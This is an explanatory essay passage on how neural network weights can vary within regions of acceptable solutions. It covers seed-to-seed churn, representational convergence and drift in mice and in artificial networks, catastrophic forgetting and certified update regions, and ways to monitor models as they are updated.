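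Neither weight averaging nor averaging the predictions of several networks trained on the same resample reliably reduced this churn. Averaging over five networks trained on different resamples cut it by 40% to 54%. This makes sense because the training data differed between runs. Averaging the weights of one run can bring them closer to the centre of an acceptable region, but that region changes with the resample.

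### Do networks become more alike as they improve?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging towards a shared statistical model of reality. Huh and colleagues compared pairs of networks by counting how many of an image's nearest neighbours were the same in both. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks were more similar to each other. Better language models, given captions of the same images, were also more similar to vision models. One proposed explanation is that each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain that work for all the tasks.

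The extent of this convergence depends on how it is measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) report in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that wider networks get higher CKA scores by chance, and that searching for the best-matching pair of layers favours deeper networks. After they corrected for both effects, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between ability and shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are close together, but not on the distances between them.

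Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, object that correcting the maximum over layers can itself remove a real trend. With the layers fixed in advance, CKA still tended to rise with language model size, so they regard global convergence as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that models also agree on a tree linking all the inputs through their closest relations, but agree less as the test of distances becomes stricter. Shi and colleagues reply that about 88% of the shared links in such trees simply join inputs to their nearest neighbours. The newest evidence, from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), favours broader agreement. It compares the internal directions that make a model more likely to produce each word or class, and finds that a single rotation approximately maps one model's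 directions onto another's.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average similarity (CKA) of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, which suggests that part of the score comes from shared architecture rather than learning.

Outputs also converge unevenly. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared Pythia models with 14 to 410 million weights, with five seeds per size. Between training steps 256 and 2,000, the predictions of models trained from different seeds moved apart, even though every model was improving. Afterwards, the larger models' predictions slowly became more alike, while the smallest models' predictions ended about as far apart as they had started. On rare words, the models' predictions ended farther apart than they were before training.

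The Platonic hypothesis and the HNC results can both be right, because the hypothesis concerns the networks that training usually produces, while the HNC results concern the networks that would also work. Huang and colleagues suggest that larger networks have more alternatives nearby, but that training selects a narrower subset of them. In one experiment, they steered a small vision transformer towards a larger one. The average CKA between the two rose from 0.78 to 0.96, and the small network kept 96% of its predictions on the probe images. The function that the small network computes therefore did not limit the similarity to 0.78. Similarity between trained networks is evidence about the training process as well as the task, and it does not make a unique solution likely.

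### What to hold fixed in a test

A benchmark score is weak evidence that two networks are the same because it fixes only one number. Huang and colleagues show how much this matters by repeating the vision transformer experiment with looser constraints on 512 labelled ImageNet images. The last column gives the share of those images on which the top prediction stayed the same once CKA with the anchor had fallen by 0.6:

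| Quantity held fixed | Number of constraints | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 outputs for each image | 512,000 | 99.3% |
| The loss on each image | 512 | 87.5% |
| The average loss | 1 | 79.3% |

A fifth of the predictions changed even with the average loss held fixed. A test of whether two networks are the same should therefore compare their full outputs on each example, or at least count how many predictions differ. If two networks agree on 10,000 randomly chosen inputs, one can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 0.03% of inputs from the same source, but this bound doesn't apply to inputs from elsewhere.

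Those other inputs need more than one test of their own. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, followed language models through fine-tuning and controlled for ordinary performance when comparing their scores on several shifted test sets. Whether a good result on one shifted set went with a good or a bad result on another depended on the model. Developers who plan to train a model further also need to compare candidates after that training, since the models that Yang and Park studied looked alike until they were trained further.

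It also helps to know how much results vary when only the seed changes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variance between such runs was about twice the sampling variance researchers usually report, so a small difference between two training recipes may be noise. Even one extra run can help identify predictions that are likely to flip. Prastalo and Jablonka retrained each chemistry model once and ranked the test molecules by how much the two versions disagreed. The top 30% of the ranking contained 58% to 100% of the predictions that flipped in other retrainings.

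## Drift during continued learning

When developers train a working network further, its weights start moving again. This movement is harmful only if it takes the weights outside the acceptable region. A network can also fail while its weights stay fixed, because a change in the task or the data can move the region. In the two-weight network, if the correct output for the input 1 changes from 1 to 1.2, the loss at every point on the curve ab = 1 rises to 0.02, four times the threshold of 0.005.

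Brains also seem to drift harmlessly. The neural activity that represents a stimulus or a place changes over days or weeks while behaviour stays the same, which neuroscientists call representational drift.

### Representational drift in mice

In *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex* (2017), Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues tracked individual neurons in five mice for about a month while the mice ran through a virtual T-shaped maze. The mice had already mastered the task, which was to turn left or right depending on whether the first walls were white or black. On a typical day, the activity of about 29% of the neurons predicted the type of trial better than chance, but only about 2% did so on every day the researchers could identify them. After about 20 days, a neuron with a clear relationship to the task was more likely to have lost or changed that relationship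 than to have kept it.

The mice still needed this part of the brain. When the researchers suppressed its activity, correct choices fell from about 85% to just above chance.

The population as a whole changed much less than individual neurons did. A decoder (a simple classifier that reads the neurons' activity) fitted on one day still beat chance on later days, though it got worse with time. Driscoll and colleagues attribute this to how the neurons changed. Many lost or gained a preference for one type of trial, but fewer than 5% switched to the opposite preference. A switch hurts the decoder more than a lost preference does, because it adds evidence for the wrong answer instead of only removing some evidence for the right one.

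Two of the mice also learned new cues while performing well on the old ones. Responses to the new cues tended to appear in neurons that had recently responded to the old ones, but activity on trials with the old cues changed no faster from day to day than before.

Drift was greater in the olfactory cortex. *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex* (Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues, 2020) followed 379 neurons in six mice for 32 days. The angle between the population's responses to the same odour on different days grew by about 1.3 degrees per day, where 90 degrees means the responses have nothing in common. A decoder that used responses from the first 200 milliseconds after a sniff identified 74% of odours on the first day and 33% on day 32, when guessing would give 25%.

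Familiarity slowed the drift. When mice smelled certain odours every day, their neural responses to those odours drifted by 0.4 degrees per day, compared with 0.9 for unfamiliar odours. Once the daily exposure stopped, responses to both drifted by about 1 degree per day. Pairing an odour with a shock did not have a similar effect. The mice kept fleeing from that odour, but their neural response to it drifted about as fast as responses to neutral odours.

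A change in internal activity is harmless only if whatever reads that activity can tolerate or adjust to the change. A fixed decoder could not remain accurate through a month of drift in the olfactory cortex, so the rest of the brain must either adjust how it reads this area or get the information elsewhere. Schoonover and colleagues therefore question whether this area establishes the identity of an odour at all. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports relatively stable responses over months in the olfactory bulb, one stage earlier.

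### Drift from learning noise in artificial networks

Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, reproduce drift in a network simple enough to analyse by hand. The network multiplies an input by one matrix to get the hidden activity, multiplies that by a second matrix, and learns to return the input unchanged. If the first matrix rotates the hidden activity and the second rotates it back, the output stays the same, so the network has a continuous set of solutions.

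Training then continues on one random example at a time, with weight decay of strength γ. The weights fluctuate within a limited range around the set of solutions and diffuse along it, which slowly rotates the hidden activity. For n independent inputs of variance 1, the mean squared angle after t steps is 2Dt, with

D = η³γ⁴(n − 1)(n + 2) / (16(1 − γ))

The learning rate η is cubed because, at a solution, the gradient has no component along the set. Noise must first push the weights off the set, with a variance proportional to η, and the squared length of the resulting step along the set adds a factor of η². With n = 3 and η = γ = 0.1, the hidden activity takes about 7 million steps to turn by one radian (57 degrees). At half the learning rate, it takes about 58 million. Without weight decay, the network could return every input exactly, so the gradient would vanish on every example and the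 drift would stop.

When one input appears more often than the others, its representation drifts more slowly than theirs, as the representations of familiar odours did in the mice. If it makes up half of the examples, its D is about 46% of theirs. The match is only partial, because daily exposure slowed drift in the mice, whereas according to the formulas frequent presentation speeds up the drift of every representation, though less for the frequent input.

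Inputs that a network has learned to ignore can also cause drift. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025) studies four kinds of network, three of which keep only the directions in which their inputs vary most. In the simplest of these, an example moves the weights away from a solution only if it has both a part that the network keeps and a part that it discards. Drift was faster when the discarded part had more variance or more dimensions. The predictions are different for drift caused by random noise added directly to the connections, so experiments could in principle distinguish the two sources.

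These networks are linear. In an ordinary image classifier, the randomness of the batches may not be enough to cause much drift. In *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks*, Aitken, Garrett and colleagues (2022) trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and kept training them after their accuracy had settled. With batch randomness as the only noise, activity in the last hidden layer drifted very little. They then added five other kinds of noise and compared the resulting drift with recordings from the visual cortex of mice. Dropout of whole neurons matched the recordings best. As in the mice, activity drifted most in the directions where it already varied most.

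With dropout, two decoders fitted to the hidden layer at different times pointed about 71 degrees apart, but each kept about 86% of its accuracy when applied to the other's data. The network's own output weights turned by only 2.6 degrees over five epochs. They could stay almost fixed because the drift was nearly perpendicular to them. Being nearly perpendicular requires no special coordination, since two random directions in a layer with many neurons are nearly perpendicular.

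Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, find that drift can have a direction. They trained a network to predict what an agent would see next as it moved along a corridor, and added random noise to every update. The loss fell quickly and then stayed level. Over a much longer period, the number of active neurons gradually fell, and those still active became more informative about the agent's position. Eventually these statistics settled, and only the tuning of individual neurons kept changing.

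Ratzon and colleagues attribute the slow middle phase to the push towards flatter solutions that Blanc and colleagues found with label noise. Without noise, gradient descent produced no change after the loss had settled. Four sets of recordings from the mouse hippocampus show the same trend, with fewer cells active over time and the active cells carrying more information. Most experiments may miss this trend because the animals already know the environment well when recording begins.

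### Evidence for and against noise in brains

These models show that noisy learning can produce drift without loss of performance, but several findings in mice don't fit a simple random walk. In Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's model, the drift is a rigid rotation, which preserves the angles between the responses to different inputs. But Schoonover and colleagues found that the similarities between responses to different odours changed in the olfactory cortex. Other areas may differ, as *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* cites earlier work in which drift within single regions was consistent with transformations that preserve these relationships.

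GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct challenge in *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*. They inhibited cells in the dentate gyrus while mice revisited familiar virtual environments, and drift fell markedly in CA1, a part of the hippocampus farther along the same circuit. They also found that drift was concentrated around the transitions between episodes, whereas steady noise within CA1 would make it build up continuously.

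Representations may drift even if the connections between neurons don't change. Haimerl and Machens (2025), in *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, simulate neurons that inhibit one another and vary only how easily each one fires. When one neuron becomes less excitable, its neighbours respond to some of its stimuli instead, and a fixed readout still works. *Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments* (2025) reports that more excitable cells drifted less. In an artificial network, a neuron's firing threshold is a trainable parameter, so changing it this way would still move the network's parameters within an acceptable region, but learning noise would not be the cause.

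*Representational drift as the consequence of ongoing memory storage* (2025) tests another hypothesis, that drift occurs because storing new memories partly overwrites old ones. Elyasaf, Rubin and Ziv report in *Novel off-context experience constrains hippocampal representational drift* that new experiences in other settings limit drift, whereas the overwriting hypothesis would lead one to expect them to increase it.

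Changes in what an animal does may also cause some apparent drift, but they do not seem to explain most of it. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* weighted images by where viewers had looked in successive sessions and fed them to an image-recognition network with fixed weights. The network's activity differed more between sessions that were farther apart. In the hippocampal study, however, virtual reality kept the environment nearly constant, and differences in behaviour did not detectably change the rate of drift. According to IFLScience's *Memories of places drift in the brain*, only 164 of 391 place cells responded to the same location on day 5 as on day 1.

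### Forgetting and the overlap of two regions

Training on a new task can move a network's weights out of the region that worked for an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk et al., 2022) describes each task as having its own acceptable region, so the weights of a network that handles both tasks must lie where the regions overlap.

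Suppose a network with two weights, x and y, has the losses

L_old = x²/9 + y²

L_new = (x − 2)² + (y − 2)²/9

and that a loss of up to 1 is acceptable on either task. The two regions are then ellipses. The old one is centred on (0, 0) and reaches 3 units along x but only 1 along y. The new one is centred on (2, 2) and reaches 1 unit along x and 3 along y. They overlap around (2, 0), where both losses are 0.44.

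Suppose the network now trains on the new task alone, starting from (0, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1. After five steps, the weights enter the new ellipse at about (1.34, 0.21). They are still well inside the old ellipse, with an old loss of 0.25, so they work for both tasks. Further training moves them towards (2, 2). They leave the old ellipse at step 21 and end with an old loss of 4.44, so the network has forgotten the old task.

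Stopping between steps 5 and 20 would have preserved both skills, but choosing when to stop requires measuring the old loss. If the new ellipse were centred on (5, 2), the two regions would not overlap, so no stopping point or training method could satisfy both tasks with these two weights.

In a real network, the regions have irregular shapes in a space of millions of dimensions. Wołczyk and colleagues cite a proof that finding where the regions overlap is NP-hard in general, so practical methods replace the old region with something simpler.

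### Penalties on old weights and old outputs

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the old region with a bowl. After the first task, it records the weights θ* and estimates the importance Fᵢ of each one from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's predicted probabilities respond to that weight. During the second task, it minimizes

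L_new(θ) + ½λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where λ is the strength of the penalty. If the importances in the ellipse example equal the curvatures of the old loss, the penalty is λ(x²/9 + y²). With λ = 1, training ends at (1.8, 0.2), where both losses are 0.40. With λ = 0.1 it ends with an old loss of 1.54, and with λ = 10 with a new loss of 1.54, so in each case one task fails.

The method stores only two extra numbers per weight and needs no old data during the new training. But it doesn't guarantee that the network will still perform well on the old task, because a large enough gradient from the new task can outweigh the penalty. It also penalizes changes to each weight separately. At (1, 1) in the network that computes ab, both weights are equally important, so the method penalizes a move along the solution curve as much as an equally large move off it.

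Raghavan and colleagues' *Engineering flexible machine learning systems by traversing functionally invariant paths* (2024) avoids this problem by penalizing changes in the outputs. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs on a sample of old inputs with respect to the weights. A small step Δ in the weights then changes those outputs by about JΔ. The method searches for steps that improve the new objective while keeping ‖JΔ‖² small, and recomputes J as the weights move. At (1, 1), a step along (1, −1) leaves the output unchanged to first order, so the penalty is zero.

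The method needs old inputs and repeated derivative calculations. It controls the outputs only approximately, and only for the sampled inputs. Errors from many small steps can add up, so HNC, a related method from Huang and colleagues, restores the outputs after each move.

### Regions with a guarantee

Wołczyk and colleagues obtain a guarantee by giving each weight an interval of allowed values, which together form a box in weight space. For every training example, they calculate, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values that each neuron can take when the weights lie anywhere in the box. They then compute the worst-case loss from the lowest output for the correct class and the highest outputs for all the others. This loss is an upper bound on the loss of every network in the box.

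In the network that computes ab, if both weights lie between 0.9 and 1.1, the output lies between 0.81 and 1.21, and the loss is at most 0.022. A square box centred on (1, 1) keeps the loss below 0.005 only if it extends no more than about 0.049 in each direction, so it leaves out nearly all of the solution curve.

The box for each new task must lie inside the box for the previous one. This keeps the average loss on an old task's training data within the bound calculated for it, without storing that data. However, each task leaves less room for the next, which reduces flexibility. Boxes can also fill very little of a curved region in many dimensions. The largest box inside an axis-aligned ellipse fills 64% of its area, but in 100 dimensions the corresponding share of the volume is about 5 × 10⁻³¹.

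In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) look for the largest "locally invariant domain" they can certify. This is a connected set of weight settings that contains the current one and in which the expected error on the old task never exceeds a limit δ. Finding the largest such set exactly is intractable, so they consider only boxes or zonotopes (shapes whose opposite sides are parallel but can be slanted). Their algorithm alternates between enlarging the region and increasing a penalty for violating the limit.

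Developers can then use any training method, as long as they move the final weights to the nearest point in the region. In the ellipse example, the largest box around (0, 0) reaches 2.12 along x and 0.71 along y. If training ends at (2, 2), they move the weights to (2, 0.71), where the old loss is 0.94 and the new loss is 0.19.

The guarantee holds for any new data and any training algorithm, even if someone chose the data maliciously. It covers only the chosen measure of error on inputs like those of the old task. Because the certificate comes from a finite sample, it has a margin of error and a small probability of being wrong. With 10,000 independent examples not used to choose the region, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 1.5 percentage points at 99% confidence.

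A certified region may be useless for learning. A region containing only the current weights is valid if their error is low enough, but it leaves no room for an update. Even a large region may extend only in directions that don't help with the next task. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore favour directions in which changing the weights has little effect on the old task, or use a small sample of the upcoming task to guide the search. For a series of tasks, they project the weights onto the overlap of all the regions, or certify one region for the tasks jointly if some old data remain. They report that their method matched or beat earlier ones at avoiding forgetting on tests that included image recognition, hate-speech detection and adaptation to new languages.

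*SafeAdapt* (2026) extends this approach to reinforcement learning, with a specification that marks certain actions in certain states as unsafe. It certifies a region of weights that meet the specification and returns the weights to that region during later training. According to the paper, simple interval bounds get looser as a network gets deeper, which shrinks the region they can certify. One reason is that intervals ignore relationships between signals. Suppose a signal lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and two paths carry it to a neuron that subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Tighter methods exist, but they need more computation.

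### Fine-tuning and forgetting in language models

Longer pretraining can make a language model easier to damage. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B pretrained on 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. After the same kind of instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token version scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. They attribute this to the weights becoming more sensitive to changes of any kind, including random noise.

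In the ellipse picture, more pretraining narrows the old region, so a step of the same length is more likely to leave it. This is consistent with Scherlis and Belrose's finding that the local volume around Pythia-31M shrank during training. Increasing model size seems to widen the region, since Chen and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models tolerated more noise.

Forgetting also depends on the training method. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers among those the model produces itself. When the two methods reached similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models, measured on the new task.

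The proposed explanation is that a new task can be solved in many ways, and reinforcement learning favours those close to what the model already does. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 50% of the time, correctly in one wording 40% of the time, and correctly in another wording 10% of the time. Rewarding both correct wordings equally can raise them to 80% and 20%, which gives a KL divergence from the original model of 0.69 nats. Supervised training on only the second wording pushes that wording towards 100%, where the divergence is 2.30 nats. Both models then always answer correctly, but the supervised model has changed much more.

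A model can lose old abilities even when its divergence on the new task is small, because it can change on inputs that the new task never includes. Models with the same pretraining loss can also respond differently to fine-tuning, as Yang and Park's models did.

### Monitoring a network during updates

The distance the weights have moved is a poor measure of harm. In the ellipse example, moving 2 units along x leaves the old loss at an acceptable 0.44, while moving 1.1 units along y raises it to 1.21. Fine-tuning likewise harmed Chen and colleagues' GPT-2 far more than much larger random changes to its weights did.

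A better check is to estimate the distance between the old and new versions in function space by comparing their outputs on a fixed set of probe inputs. Developers can take unlabelled probe inputs from ordinary use. With labelled examples, they can also check whether the changes are improvements.

Developers should compare each update with a fixed reference version as well as with the previous update. If the limit is a change in 1% of answers per update and each update changes 0.5%, every update passes, but after 20 updates up to 10% of answers may differ from the original version's. Small changes also built up in the mouse recordings, where a drift of about 1 degree per day was hardly noticeable overnight but left the original decoder close to chance after a month.

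Random probes also miss rare failures. If an update breaks a network's behaviour on one input in 100,000, a set of 10,000 random probes has about a 90% chance of missing the failure. Developers therefore need separate probes for rare situations where a failure would be serious, such as requests that a model should refuse.

Tools that read a network's internal activity need separate checks. A classifier trained to detect some property from the hidden layers of one version of a network may fail on a later version, even if both versions give the same outputs. Similarly, decoders fitted to a mouse's brain activity lost accuracy while the mouse's behaviour stayed the same. Refitting the classifier after each update solves this if labelled examples of the property are available.

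None of these comparisons with an earlier version can detect that the acceptable region has moved. When the correct output of the two-weight network changed from 1 to 1.2, its weights and outputs stayed the same, so only new examples with correct answers would have revealed the error.
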